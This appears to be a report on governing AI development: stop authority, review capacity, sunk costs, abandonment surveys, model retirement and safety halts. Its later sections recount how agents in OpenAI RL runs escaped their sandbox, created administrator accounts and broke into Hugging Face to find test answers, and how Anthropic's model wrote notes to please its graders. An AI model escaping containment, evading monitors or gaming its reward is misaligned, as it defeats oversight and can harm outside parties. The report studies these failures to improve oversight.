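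The Hugging Face incident is a harder test of the paper's measures. Engineers at OpenAI saw some of the agents' unauthorised traffic in May 2026, but nobody understood its wider significance until an audit in July. A named decision-maker with full power to stop the work would have had no reason to use that power in May. In June, on-call staff did have a warning but let the evaluation continue. Staff lacked understanding and a willingness to act on weak evidence, and the first two measures don't directly provide either. A rule that no later stage may begin until someone has explained the odd traffic would have been more useful, and the third measure includes such a rule.

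The two figures can show when checking is falling behind. Suppose a developer finishes a new model every eight weeks and an independent review takes eleven, about as long as METR spent analysing Anthropic's internal data for its November review. A team that reviews one model at a time would complete fewer than five reviews a year, while the developer would finish six or seven models. But the time a review takes doesn't measure its quality, as Rosenbacke and colleagues acknowledge, and a company can move either figure by changing when it starts counting.

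They also extend the idea of a named decider to AI agents, which keep following an instruction after the person who gave it has moved on. Each agent would have an owner, a one-line purpose, only the permissions that purpose needs, and an expiry date. These details would fit easily into the register of projects.

The evidence for the whole design is mostly analogy. Rosenbacke and colleagues collected fifty older mechanisms, including referees, juries and bank supervisors, but they chose the examples themselves and didn't compare organisations with and without such mechanisms. Some of the mechanisms failed. Switzerland's financial regulator had broad powers over Credit Suisse and had worried about it for years, but never used its strongest power before the bank collapsed in 2023. Three of the four authors disclose that they work on tools for reviewing decisions. The paper's easiest proposal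 to adopt, publishing who can stop what, is still worth trying because it reveals no technical secrets and a company can do it alone.

### The case against a strong refuser

Delay is the most common objection to a second approver. In the earlier example of 20 projects, four of them unsafe, replacing one full review with two independent rushed ones would let through 0.16 fewer unsafe projects on average, saving $8 million at $50 million each. It would also wrongly block 1.4 more safe projects, at a cost of about $4.7 million if each takes $3.25 million to clear. The second approver is worth having on these figures, but only if the pair's catch rate for unsafe projects is at least 2.3 percentage points higher than a single reviewer's, which it might not be if both people have the same blind spots.

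**Lack of expertise** is a stronger objection, especially to giving outsiders a veto. An outside supervisor depends on the developer for information, and many of the people who can interpret it have worked for a developer or will later. Rosenbacke and colleagues propose a waiting period before anyone moves between developers and supervisors, and a short emergency stop that only an independent body could extend. The waiting period would also shrink an already small pool of candidates.

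One objection to having several approvers is **diffused responsibility**, where nobody feels responsible for the decision. Naming one person fixes this but can make that person too cautious. A surgeon judged only on death rates can improve them by refusing the sickest patients, and an officer blamed for accidents but not for delays has a similar reason to refuse projects. Reviewing how the person reached a decision, instead of how it turned out, reduces the problem. Recording the projects they blocked that later proved safe also helps.

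### Outside evaluators inside the company

In September 2026, Anthropic pledged to give independent evaluators permanent access like an employee's, and Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised the same. On 16 November OpenAI signed agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. Transluce will look for gaps in OpenAI's own alignment tests, and Goodfire will study what happens inside models during training. ITPro reports that Goodfire's main audience is OpenAI's own researchers, although it will also publish findings.

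The most detailed public terms are Apollo's, quoted in thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*. Six people will work inside OpenAI for four months and publish two reports. They will assess four claims, including that training did not encourage models to subvert their developers and that monitors would detect the reasoning behind any attempt. OpenAI can remove confidential information, including evidence, from the reports, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can say how the removals affect its conclusions.

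This is an improvement, at least in one contract. In the December 2025 study, all twelve developers scored zero on whether they promise not to interfere with outside evaluators' findings.

The access is still much narrower than an employee's. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety group Nightingale, objected that only two of the four organisations seem able to talk to staff and that none can read the company's internal messages, according to HeadTopics' *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), a repost of an NPR report. If an employee who isn't on a pre-approved list contacts Apollo, Apollo must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. Apollo also can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo establishes it independently. Under these rules, an employee with bad news may reasonably decide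 to keep quiet.

OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for embedded evaluations, that assessors can ask to speak to other staff, and that it expects to deepen the arrangement. thezvi welcomes the programme but argues it falls short of Altman's promise.

Even with generous terms, there would soon be too few people to do the work. Apollo's team will provide 24 person-months, or about 3,600 hours at 150 hours per person a month, which allows 900 hours for each of the four claims. A team of six working in four-month stints could cover three companies a year, so covering the twelve developers in the study once a year would take 24 people for these four claims alone. Developers would compete with the evaluators to hire those people.

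The outside evaluators can't make a company stop, either. Apollo's terms concern what it may see and publish, so it will still have to persuade OpenAI's leadership to act on its findings. Rosenbacke and colleagues propose paying evaluators from a pooled fund and giving them a contractual right to stop a short list of actions, such as letting agents operate outside a sandbox. Bank supervision in the United States began similarly. Before there was a central bank, an association of New York banks examined its members and could expel them.

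### Which authorities can block a model

The European Commission has the clearest legal power over general-purpose models. Under Article 93 of the EU AI Act, it can request that a provider restrict, withdraw or recall a model. If the provider doesn't comply, the Commission can fine it up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Under the Act's timetable, these powers began on 2 August 2026. OpenAI has made its Irish subsidiary responsible for complying with the EU's code of practice, and the subsidiary's board oversees the risks for EU purposes. The Commission's powers apply to models on the EU market, so it probably couldn't have used them against the internal prototype that attacked Hugging Face.

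China's 2023 rules on generative AI require providers of generative AI services offered to the public to undergo a security assessment and register their algorithms if the services could influence public opinion. Regulators can suspend a service that breaks the rules. The rules don't cover models that a company develops without offering them to the public.

California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act requires large developers to publish their safety policies, including how they manage internal use. A developer that breaks its own policy can face a fine of up to $1 million per violation, but the Act does not let the state veto a release. A project expected to earn $50 million would still be profitable after a dozen such fines. Developers also have a reason to word their policies vaguely, since they can be fined for breaking them.

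In November 2026, California sued OpenAI. ITPro reports that the attorney general, Rob Bonta, described the Hugging Face incident as one of 80 that showed a "loss of control". A court can order a company to stop a practice, but in a contested case this can take years unless a judge grants an interim order. The White House Accord, which OpenAI cites as one reason for admitting outside assessors, is voluntary.

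The law protects hospitals more with some systems they buy than with others. In the United States, software that sorts scans by urgency is generally a medical device, so the Food and Drug Administration must clear it before sale and can order a recall. A transcription tool built on the same base model may need no clearance, in which case only the hospital's own staff can refuse it.

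## Ending projects that are not worth finishing

A project can pass every safety review and still be a poor use of the people and computing power it takes up. If managers end it, its reviewers can check something else. Many organisations end such projects late, or never, because nobody has to decide whether they should continue.

### Counting only what is still to come

Suppose an organisation has spent 80 on a project, in the units of $100,000 used earlier. Finishing it will cost another 20 and should bring in 15. Managers should stop, because they would lose 80 by stopping and 85 by finishing. If they expected 25 back instead, they should finish, because they would then lose 75. The 80 already spent is part of the loss either way, so it doesn't affect which option is better.

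The psychologist Barry Staw (1981) gives the general rule that an organisation should put resources into a project when the future benefits exceed the future costs, ignoring past losses that it doesn't expect to recur. Northcraft (1986) points out that when a project has large costs at the start, small payments near the end often yield large returns, even if those returns never cover the original outlay. A manager may therefore be right to finish a disappointing pretraining run that is 95% complete.

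The future costs include review. Suppose the remaining 20 consists of 8 for staff and computing and 12 for review, which is 16 hours at the $75,000 an hour implied by the earlier example. A manager who looks only at the project's own budget would continue, expecting to spend 8 and gain 15. But other projects could use those review hours to produce value of 12, so finishing costs 20 in total, more than the 15 it would gain. Review hours are worth this much only while reviewers are the bottleneck. The comparison should also include follow-up reviews after release, the expected cost of accidents and any penalty for stopping.

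The work remaining on an AI project is hard to estimate. In *Five Fatal Assumptions* (2026), Soundaramourty, Kilic and Chenchaiah, three engineers at Cisco, argue that raising a system's accuracy from 85% to 95% often takes ten times as much effort. They also calculate that if any agent in a system may hand work to any other, five agents need 20 tests and ten need 90. A team may also meet its accuracy target and then find that the lawyers won't accept the system's rate of invented answers. The engineers propose that teams re-estimate the remaining work at set checkpoints, but they haven't tested whether this improves the estimates.

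A team's past spending helps managers judge its estimates of the remaining cost, although it is not a reason to continue the project. Suppose a project would bring in 25 and its team says it needs 20 more, so managers continue. Three months later the team has spent the 20 and says it needs another 20. If this keeps happening, managers have good reason to doubt the next estimate, and might reasonably conclude that each payment of 20 has only an even chance of finishing the project. They would then be paying 20 for an expected return of 12.5, and should stop.

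### Stopping by early results

Many projects compete with close alternatives, such as 16 training runs that differ only in their settings. In that case, a developer can drop the weaker ones before they finish. Jamieson and Talwalkar (2015), in *Non-stochastic Best Arm Identification and Hyperparameter Optimization*, studied a method called *successive halving*: train every candidate for a short time, discard the worst half, and repeat until one is left. If a full run takes 16 units of computing, the 16 runs would go like this:

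| Runs still going | Trained up to | Units used in this round |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | 1 | 16 |
| 8 | 2 | 8 |
| 4 | 4 | 8 |
| 2 | 8 | 8 |
| 1 | 16 | 8 |

The total is 48 units, compared with 256 for training all 16 runs fully. If each finished model needs a 30-hour review, the method also cuts review time from 480 hours to 30, because only the winner is reviewed. Runs that use tools still need monitoring from the first unit, because they can cause harm before anyone discards them.

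The method fails when early results don't predict final ones. A run whose learning rate rises slowly at the start may look worse than the others at first and finish ahead of them. If the best run has a 90% chance of surviving each cut, it has only a 66% chance of surviving all four. *Hyperband* (2016), which builds on successive halving, proves that the method returns a nearly best run if the budget is large enough. The budget needed depends on how quickly the runs settle towards their final results, which a developer seldom knows in advance. One precaution is to cut later. Training all 16 runs for 4 units and then finishing the best four would take 112 units, less than half the compute needed to finish all 16, and the best run would have to survive only one cut.

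Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Reading the Tea Leaves, Again*, tested how well forecasters can predict a run from its beginning. They collected 682 real training runs, showed each forecaster the first 20% of a run, with its settings, description and code, and asked it to predict the rest. They scored forecasts on a scale where 0 is no better than assuming the curve stays where it is and 1 is perfect. On the smooth loss curves of pretraining and fine-tuning, the best language model scored 0.66 and the best curve-fitting method 0.62. On the noisy reward curves of RL, the scores were 0.43 and 0.13. No method reliably predicted which runs would fail.

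Zhao and colleagues also trained runs in which a code change took effect only after the first 20% of training. Keeping whichever run was ahead at that point picked the better run in 46% of 36 pairs, slightly worse than chance. Two language models given a description of the change got all 36 right. These were small pilot studies, but they give developers a reason to ask what a design is supposed to do later in training before stopping it for a poor start.

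Developers also save computing by choosing settings on a small model and transferring them to a large one. *Statistical Properties of Training & Generalization* (2026) explains that if the settings are copied unchanged, the larger model may not even outperform the smaller one. Developers therefore use rules that rescale settings such as the learning rate as a model grows. *Beyond the Black Box* (2026), a survey of theory about language models, calls one widely studied set of these rules, μP (maximal update parametrisation), a breakthrough. In *Completed Hyperparameter Transfer across Modules, Width, Depth, Batch and Duration*, Mlodozeniec, Ablin and colleagues (2025), most of them at Apple, tuned a 50-million-parameter model and used the rescaled settings, with no further tuning, in a run that took about 600 times as much computation. The settings still worked, and tuning each part of the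 model separately made the large run 1.32 times as fast. The best learning rate did not carry over to longer training until they adjusted it for training length too.

Another approach is to run a range of small experiments, fit a formula to the best settings and extrapolate. *Improving Data-Constrained Scaling with Hyperparameter Transfer and Ensembling* (2026) used this method to predict settings for a budget 16 times larger than that of the experiments, and they did much better than settings kept fixed.

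These methods are less reliable for fine-tuning. *The Shape of the DPO Hyperparameter Landscape* (2026) examines direct preference optimisation, which trains a model on pairs of better and worse answers. Settings that ranked well on the smaller Qwen3 models tended to rank badly on the larger ones, and on one overall measure the rankings for the 8-billion and 14-billion-parameter models were practically unrelated. A short run of the model the developer wants to train could be a better guide than results from a neighbouring size.

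All these predictions concern performance. If a small model can't break into a computer, a reviewer learns little about whether a model 600 times more expensive could. Choosing the early leader can also favour a dangerous run, since a model that has learned to cheat its tests may score highest. A developer that uses successive halving on RL runs should therefore read transcripts from the leading runs before each cut, and test the winner for dangerous abilities as if nobody had tested the smaller models.

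### Why people keep failing projects going

People who agree that sunk costs should be ignored may not ignore them when the failing project is their own. In *Knee-Deep in the Big Muddy*, Staw (1976) asked 240 business students to play a financial executive at a company with two main divisions. Half of them chose which division would receive $10 million for research and development, and the other half were told that someone else had chosen. Staw then told some students that the chosen division had done well and others that it had done badly, and asked everyone to divide another $20 million between the two divisions.

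The students who had made the choice themselves and seen it go badly gave that division the most, about $13 million on average. The other three groups gave it between $8 million and $9.5 million. Staw called this *escalation of commitment*, and later attributed at least part of it to self-justification. People want their earlier decision to look rational, and investing more might still prove it right.

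Later attempts to replicate Staw's result have had mixed outcomes. Białek and colleagues (2021), in *Escalation of commitment is independent of numeracy and cognitive reflection*, found no evidence of escalation among 365 participants, who invested more in the more promising projects. *A Replication and Extension of Three Studies Investigating Escalation of Commitment* (2025), a preregistered study, found partial support for Staw's result. The original experiment was also a role-play in which students had no money or career at stake.

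People sometimes become less willing to continue a project as its losses grow. Garland (1990) gave geologists scenarios about oil drilling. The more dry wells a venture had already drilled, the less willing the geologists were to pay for another and the less likely they thought the next well was to find oil. Students who answered the same questions showed a similar trend, but it was not statistically significant.

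A likely explanation is that a dry well gives a geologist clear evidence about the next one, while poor results from a company division could mean either that it is failing or that it needs more money. Results from AI projects are often ambiguous in the same way. A fine-tuned model that answers 80% of queries correctly might reach 95% with a better dataset, or might never get there, and the person best placed to judge is usually the one who proposed the project.

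Project owners also have rational reasons to persist. If a project ends, its owner may lose a team and a share of the computing budget, while the organisation gets most of the benefit of stopping. Colleagues may trust someone who persists more than someone who gives up. An organisation has to change those incentives as well as warn people about sunk costs.

### Remedies

*Deescalation Strategies* (Simonson and Staw, 1992) compared several remedies. Three worked best: making a bad outcome less threatening to the person deciding, setting minimum targets in advance that would force a change of course if missed, and judging people by how they made a decision instead of how it turned out.

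The second of these supports writing down in advance the criteria for ending a project, as for a gate. For the billing fine-tune in the sample register, the entry might read "ends on 2 April unless it answers 90% of test queries correctly and needs no more than 20 further review hours". But a team with a written target may work towards the test instead of the customers' needs, and a target set in January may be wrong by April if a better base model has come out. Whoever changes the target should have to record why.

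Staw's experiment suggests having a different person decide whether to continue a project, because people who hadn't made the first choice gave less to the failing division. Dunegan, Barton and Duchon, in *An Empirical Test of Staw and Ross Prescriptions*, tested this idea in a working organisation instead of a classroom and found conditional support for it. They found no support for another popular remedy, reducing the risk that a project will fail. *Knee-deep in the big muddy*, an entry in FORRT's replication database, lists the outcome of a 2022 study of changing who is responsible as mixed.

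A new decision-maker also has to learn about the project. If that takes 10 hours, doing it every quarter for 40 projects would use 400 of the review team's 900 hours. An organisation could instead hand over only the projects that miss their targets. If 10 of the 40 do, this takes 100 hours. The new person may also be too keen to stop, since they lose nothing by ending a predecessor's project and free money for their own. They should have to show the same comparison of remaining value and remaining cost that the owner would.

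A project with a fixed end date stops unless someone makes the case for more time, so ending it does not depend on someone taking the trouble to stop it. The argument for end dates rests more on arithmetic than on experiments. As with the expiry dates on conditional approvals, if the average project runs for six months instead of a year, half as many run at once and follow-up reviews take half the hours. Extensions can become automatic, so an owner who asks for one should have to apply the sunk-cost rule again, using what the last period actually cost.

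The last remedy is to cap the number of projects, so that a new one can start only when another ends. Managers then have to compare a struggling project with a particular alternative instead of asking whether it might still succeed. In an experiment with 100 business students, McCain (1986) found that having other investments available limited escalation. Students who escalated at first also cut back later, which suggests that some overspending corrects itself if people see enough results. Teams can get around a cap by combining several projects into one, so someone has to check what each entry in the register contains.

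### How often deployers abandon AI projects

In the most useful survey of abandonment, S&P Global (2025) questioned 1,006 mid-level and senior professionals in North America and Europe. The share of companies that had abandoned most of their AI initiatives before production rose from 17% to 42% in a year. On average, companies said they scrapped 46% of projects between proof of concept and broad adoption.

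The 42% is a share of companies, not projects, so a company that drops six of its ten pilots counts the same as one that drops 600 of 1,000. Abandoning projects may also be good management. In a post about the same survey, the blogger kcalhoon says Johnson & Johnson cut about 900 AI projects to fewer than 90. In a survey, the company would be recorded as having abandoned most of its initiatives, whether the dropped projects were good or bad. In the earlier example of approving a project in stages, managers expected to end it 70% of the time, and that plan made better use of review hours than committing to it fully.

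Other surveys are weaker, and companies that sell something related to the answer paid for many of them:

- Alteryx (2026), which sells data software, surveyed 1,400 leaders in 2025 and reported that fewer than one in four AI pilots reach production, with poor data among the obstacles.
- Orgvue's *92% of organizations have invested in AI* (2026) found that 35% of organisations had seen AI projects fail and another 43% had projects stuck in the pilot stage. Orgvue sells workforce planning software, and its chief executive called failed deployments "a workforce design problem".
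- DDN, which sells data infrastructure, commissioned a survey of 600 leaders at large American companies. According to Inc. Russia, it found that infrastructure problems had frozen or stopped more than half of AI initiatives.

Each sponsor may be partly right, but respondents choosing from a sponsor's list of causes can pick only what is on it.

Some surveys are also too small, or were run too early, to support the headline. The Tribune's *Companies pull back on AI as weak workplace collaboration hurts results* reports that 18% of organisations had rolled back or abandoned AI initiatives. The 775 respondents came from only 104 organisations, so the figure represents about 19 of them, and the true share could easily be anywhere from 11% to 25%. A 2026 report in the Russian newspaper Ведомости, *Бизнес свернул или отложил 9 из 10 проектов по внедрению генеративного ИИ* ("Businesses wound up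 or postponed nine in ten generative AI projects"), relies on a survey of about 50 large companies. Only 7–10% of pilots launched in 2025 had reached full use, but the rest included pilots that were still running. The survey took place between December 2025 and February 2026, when a pilot that began in the autumn was only a few months old.

ITWeb's *Rising token costs and governance force AI adoption strategy rethink* reports that 98% of 1,500 technology leaders surveyed for Cloudera, a data company, had withdrawn an AI deployment because of errors, invented answers or unexpected behaviour. This figure is probably not very informative, because it counts any organisation that has ever withdrawn a deployment. If each deployment independently had a 10% chance of withdrawal, an organisation with 40 deployments would have a 98.5% chance of withdrawing at least one. A low figure might have been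 more worrying, since, as Cloudera vice-president Warren Olivier pointed out, an organisation can withdraw only the deployments it is watching.

Surveys disagree about why projects end, partly because they ask different questions. S&P Global's respondents most often named data privacy, security and cost, but they were asked about challenges to using AI, not reasons for ending a project. *Enterprises need to connect AI to the right data* (Hale, 2026) covers a report in which over half of firms had abandoned AI projects because of unclear goals. According to Orgvue, 57% of leaders deployed AI because their competitors had. Ведомости adds that some companies launched projects for publicity instead of practical use. These reasons are related, because a team can't compare a project's remaining value with its remaining cost if nobody said what the project was supposed to achieve. S&P Global also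 found that companies with fewer failures were more likely to consider compliance, risk and the availability of data when choosing projects. That could be why they had fewer failures, or it could be a sign of generally better management.

Gartner, a research and advisory company, predicted that more than 40% of agentic AI projects would be cancelled by 2027. *AI safety in projects*, from the British project managers' association APM, repeats the forecast and Gartner's reasons for it: rising costs, unclear business value and inadequate risk controls. People often quote the 40% alongside survey results, but it should be treated separately because the cancellations had not happened when Gartner made the prediction. A Gartner survey found that only 22% of organisations had scaled AI across several business units or put AI first in how they work. That doesn't confirm the forecast, because an organisation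 can keep an AI project in one department for years without cancelling it.

In the same survey, about 11% of organisations had no idea what their own function spent on AI in 2025. These organisations would struggle to estimate the cost of finishing a project.

Projects that neither succeed nor end may use more review time than abandoned ones. In *Agentic AI Use Cases*, Hanselman and Johnston (2026) discuss S&P Global's next survey. It found that many initiatives were stuck in limited deployment and that organisations struggled to measure their return, although respondents thought most projects delivered value. Each stalled project still needs follow-up, and none is likely to produce a result bad enough to make someone end it.

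### Developers that dropped a product or model

OpenAI's video generator Sora is a well-documented case of a developer ending a product for commercial reasons. OpenAI launched the Sora app in September 2025 and announced on 24 March 2026 that it would close the app. *OpenAI is shutting down its Sora video app just months after launch* (2026), a CNN report published by WSVN, quotes a spokesperson on the company's growing demand for computing and says OpenAI had to make trade-offs on products that were expensive to run. Downloads fell from about 3.3 million in November to 1.1 million in February, according to The Indian Express' *Why OpenAI is shutting down its viral AI video app Sora*.

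OpenAI ended Sora as part of a wider change of direction. Sam Altman had declared a "code red" in December 2025 as competition increased, and Fidji Simo, OpenAI's head of applications, told staff they could not let "side quests" distract them. Business Today's *OpenAI kills Sora as Sam Altman bets the company on coders* reports that the company was also merging its ChatGPT desktop app, Codex coding tool and web browser into one product. A merger can save reviewers time, because three products that share one set of permissions need one security review instead of three. But the combined product still needs its own review, like the linked email and records agents in the earlier example.

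Closing Sora also ended a deal in which Disney had agreed to invest $1 billion in OpenAI and license its characters. OpenAI would have been right to count this as a cost of stopping, but the cost was less than $1 billion because Disney would have received shares in return. Stopping also freed the chips that Sora would have kept using and spared OpenAI further work on copyright complaints and deepfakes. PetaPixel's *OpenAI Kills Sora and Loses Disney's $1B Investment* (2026), citing The Wall Street Journal, says some employees had been surprised by how many resources the project received when demand seemed weak. OpenAI has not published figures that would show whether the decision was right or came too late.

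The closure of Sora may not have been final either. The Information's *OpenAI’s Plan To Revive Sora* describes a plan in the autumn of 2026 to bring the product back. Closing it may still have been right, because the value of a video product or the price of computing can change in six months. But OpenAI had said that the Sora team would move to research on simulating the physical world for robotics, and rebuilding a team is expensive. Managers who think a project might return should estimate the cost of restarting it before they end it, and keep the data, code and review records.

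Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, had promised Gemini 3.5 Pro for June 2026. *Google announces Gemini 4 flagship AI model after months of delays*, a Reuters report in The Business Times, says that by 30 September Google no longer planned to release it and had announced a larger model, Gemini 4 Argon. Engadget's *Google's first Gemini 4 model is 'Argon'* infers that Google chose to concentrate on Gemini 4. If so, the sunk-cost rule would explain the choice. Google had already spent much of what 3.5 Pro would cost, but each month of delay reduced what the model could still earn before a better one replaced it, and testing, launching and supporting it would have taken staff from Gemini 4. Google has not explained the decision in detail, and the model may have been weak. OpenAI, by contrast, shelved GPT-6.1 Astra because of safety concerns.

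Dropping a model before release doesn't finish the work, because staff may still be using it. The project's register entry should stay open until someone has shut down the model's agents, revoked their passwords and decided whether to delete the weights or store them securely.

### Retiring a model that customers still use

Retiring a released model is harder because other people have built on it. A developer that follows the sunk-cost rule could still decide badly if it counts only its own costs. Suppose an old model earns 40 a year, costs 25 to run and needs 24 hours of review, worth another 18. Keeping it loses 3 a year, so such a developer would retire it immediately.

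But suppose 200 customers depend on the model, and each would spend $20,000 testing and moving to a new one with six months' notice, or $40,000 if rushed. An immediate shutdown would cost the customers an extra $4 million, or 40 units, and save the developer 1.5 units over those six months. Customers will have to move eventually, so this is an argument for long notice, not for keeping the model indefinitely.

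Some of this burden falls on the customers' reviewers. If the 200 customers are hospitals and each gives the replacement a 20-hour review, one developer's decision creates 4,000 hours of review, possibly all in the same month. A hospital can protect itself by asking for a minimum notice period in the contract and by keeping the test cases from the first review to rerun on the new model.

Advance notice that a model will be retired helps its users only if they have another model to move to. *Gemini 4 Argon is for cyber defenders only*, a post on the EveryDev.ai blog, opens with a developer's question on the forum Hacker News in September 2026. His company ran millions of cases through a Google model, and he asked whether Google had killed "its enterprise workhorse model". At the end of that month, only selected security partners could use Google's newest model, and Gemini 3.1 Pro was still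 officially a preview, which companies may hesitate to rely on.

Some users object to losing a model even when a stronger one is available. OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5 in ChatGPT in August 2025 and, after many complaints, restored the old model for paying users within days. When it closed Sora, it promised to publish the dates when the app and developer access would end, and to explain how users could keep their work.

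Safety can be a reason either to retire an old model or to keep it. An old model may lack newer safeguards, and the developer has to keep monitoring it with staff who could be checking its successor. But testers and customers know the old model's faults, while the new one may fail in ways nobody has seen. If the old model has a serious fault, the developer should withdraw it immediately and help customers cope with the disruption. Otherwise, it can first close the model to new customers, announce a final date, and switch the model off for an hour or two some weeks before then. Customers who have forgotten they depend on the model will find out while the developer can still turn it back on.

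## Halting work for safety and restarting it

A halt for safety often begins with a single alert, and whoever is on duty has to act before anyone knows how serious the problem is. Managers then have to decide which work to stop, what evidence to keep and what would justify a restart. OpenAI and Anthropic both halted work for safety several times in 2026, and nearly everything known about those halts comes from the companies' own accounts.

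### The July incident at OpenAI

In May and June 2026, OpenAI started RL runs for several research models that it never meant to release. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), many of the agents in these runs were supposed to work alone and offline. But agents left notes for one another in an internal service that supplied them with software, and some used weaknesses in the service to reach the internet.

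OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026) gives the dates of what followed:

| Date | What happened | What staff did |
|---|---|---|
| 27 June | A monitoring tool flagged agents probing the research network | Traced it to a hacking evaluation; on-call staff advised that the run need not stop |
| 4–5 July | Agents overloaded the service, and responders found that agents had administrator access to it | Took the service offline, revoked the agents' credentials and blocked the routes they knew about |
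| 7 July | | Restarted hacking evaluations |
| 8 July | Agents reached the internet by another route | |
| 11–13 July | Agents broke into Hugging Face, looking for answers to their test questions | |
| 19–20 July | A new alert led OpenAI to link its agents to the break-in | Stopped the evaluation and blocked it from running again |

The first alert came two weeks before the break-in, so a halt on 27 June might have prevented it. OpenAI halted the evaluations on 5 July, but this didn't prevent the break-in because it restarted them two days later. Responders had fixed the faults they knew about, but the leaders of the response did not know that agents were exchanging messages, which another team had seen in May. OpenAI now accepts that it should have responded sooner to some of the early signs.

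### What triggers a halt, and who may call one

The clearest case for halting work is when an agent crosses a boundary it was supposed to be unable to cross. If reviewers approved a run because the agent had no internet access, a successful connection removes the reason for their approval, even if the agent did no damage.

A test result can also trigger a halt before anything goes wrong, as OpenAI's August finding about Astra's cyber abilities did. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that OpenAI said Astra had played no part in the Hugging Face break-in. OpenAI also told the White House about the delay, though it didn't have to.

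A third kind of trigger is a sign that training is teaching the wrong thing. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) reports that in February staff noticed Mythos Preview, then in RL training, writing notes to "the reviewer" in its code, even in tasks that mentioned no reviewer. It was also adding excessive disclaimers to earn a reward meant for honesty. The model was learning to please its graders, and Anthropic stopped to undo this even though nobody had been harmed.

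Whoever receives the alert needs the authority to stop the work. Suppose a halt needs the consent of two people, and each independently answers a night call within half an hour 80% of the time. Both will answer in time for only 64% of alerts, leaving 36% without a prompt decision. If either person can stop the work alone, only 4% of alerts will go unanswered. Restarting the work should require both people to agree, because a missed call then only prolongs the halt.

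OpenAI has promised clearer rules on who can stop a run and who can approve a restart, but its public summary doesn't name them or their positions. For the most serious alerts, OpenAI now pages its safety, security and research teams together. The research team can explain what the run is supposed to do, which may save a lot of time. But it also has the most to lose from a halt, so it shouldn't be able to dismiss an alert on its own.

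Software can make some of the decisions to halt work. During its summer pause, Anthropic built a classifier that looks for models trying to escape a test environment or getting internet access unexpectedly. The classifier blocks the action before it runs, ends the task and alerts a person. Anthropic had to modify the version it uses in RL training to avoid rewarding the model for evading the classifier. OpenAI eventually wants fully automatic shutdown for severe problems.

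### How long it takes to stop

Noticing a problem, deciding to halt work and carrying out the order all take time. OpenAI aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes of its monitoring system picking up worrying activity. If the alert suggests a critical breach, the pause rule gives staff another 30 minutes to prove it false. Carrying out the order should take at most 35 seconds with Control Room, a central system that OpenAI announced on 9 November. The three limits add up to about an hour.

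Responding within an hour would have been fast enough in July, when agents took three days to get from the open internet into Hugging Face's servers. It would be too slow to stop an agent that was about to publish a stolen file. A team that handles such files could pause the run as soon as the alert arrives and investigate afterwards, though each false alarm would lose it up to half an hour of work.

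The September incident is a better test because the 30-minute rule already existed. An agent in an RL run was trying to identify a person from clues in a blog post. It was supposed to search only a stored copy of the web, but it found a gap in the network filtering and sent questions to an outside chatbot through it. Exame's *OpenAI reforça isolamento de IAs após acesso indevido à internet* (2026) reports that the monitor raised an alert within 15 minutes and that a person began reviewing it three minutes later. The run should have stopped automatically at that point but didn't, and staff stopped it by hand about two and a half hours after the review began.

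NDTV's *OpenAI Builds A 'Kill Switch' To Stop Risky AI Model Work* quotes OpenAI's explanation that the failure of the automatic stop caused confusion about "whether it should have been stopped". Perhaps staff assumed that the system would have stopped the run if there were a serious problem. Responders therefore need to know that an automatic stop's failure to act is a system fault, not evidence of how dangerous the run is. If the alert was covered by the 30-minute rule, staff missed the limit by about two hours.

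Control Room would have shortened only part of that delay. Raj (2026) explains in *Stopped in 35 secs* that every research job must have an approved safety case and gets an identification number when it starts. Whenever the job requests output from a model, the servers running the model check that number with Control Room, and they refuse the request if the number has been cancelled. Stopping a job takes 35 seconds because the servers rely on a store of recent approvals to handle the volume of requests. OpenAI is trying to eliminate this delay.

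Control Room, OpenAI's system for halting experiments, doesn't depend on researchers' own code, which changes often and may be faulty. Its 35-second halt time starts when it receives the order, so it doesn't include the time people spend deciding. Diario TI's *OpenAI ya puede cortar en 35 segundos cualquier experimento con sus modelos* notes that OpenAI did not explicitly present Control Room as a response to September's delay. CIOL's *OpenAI Builds 35-Second Kill Switch for Risky AI Research* reports that OpenAI has published no independent tests of the figure, and no data on how often it has used the system or how many of those halts were false alarms.

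In 35 seconds, a job with 1,000 agents, each acting every five seconds, could take 7,000 more actions. The program that launched the agents may also keep running, although it can no longer get output from the model. On 20 July, responders had to remove 22 administrator accounts that agents had created. Shutting down every model would have left those accounts in place.

OpenAI also replayed the July incident and estimates that its current monitoring system would have paged the security team more than a day before the break-in. This is weak evidence of how the monitor would handle a different kind of incident, because OpenAI had improved its ability to catch the kinds of behaviour found in July. The earlier warning would also have helped only if staff had acted on it, and in June they let the run continue.

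### How much to stop

Stopping every project is the quickest decision, but each one then needs a check before it restarts. Suppose staff find a fault in a service, and eight of the 40 projects in the earlier example use it. Two of the eight are in the high tier, four in the middle and two in the low. Suppose also that a restart review takes a quarter as long as the original review, so it takes 20 hours for a high-tier project, 5 hours for a middle-tier one and half an hour for a low-tier one. Checking whether a project uses the service takes an hour.

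| What managers stop | Review hours before all can restart | Affected projects still running |
|---|---|---|
| All 40 projects | 200 | None |
| The six high-tier projects | 120 | Six |
| Only the eight that use the service | 101 | All eight, until staff identify them |
| All 40, then release the 32 unaffected ones | 101 | None |

Stopping by risk tier is also quick, because the register already lists the tiers, but it stops four projects that don't have the problem and misses six that do. Stopping only the affected projects is precise but leaves them running while staff identify them. The last option takes the same number of review hours and avoids that risk, but it leaves computing power idle for the few days the sorting takes.

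The restart reviews also delay other work. In the earlier example, ordinary reviews took 800 of the team's 900 hours a quarter. If reviewers spend nearly three weeks on 200 hours of restart checks while project teams keep submitting work, about 178 hours of ordinary reviews will be waiting when they finish. With only 100 spare hours a quarter, the team would need more than five months to catch up. If the restart checks took only 101 hours, it would need less than three months. If the register also listed the shared services each project uses, staff could skip most of the sorting, and the total for restart checks would fall to 61 hours.

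The order of restarts also affects how long projects wait. If managers stop everything, the average project waits about four days when reviewers begin with the 20 low-tier projects, but more than two weeks when they begin with the high tier, although the reviewers do the same work. One reason to depart from the low-tier-first order is that some projects, such as safety research, help others restart.

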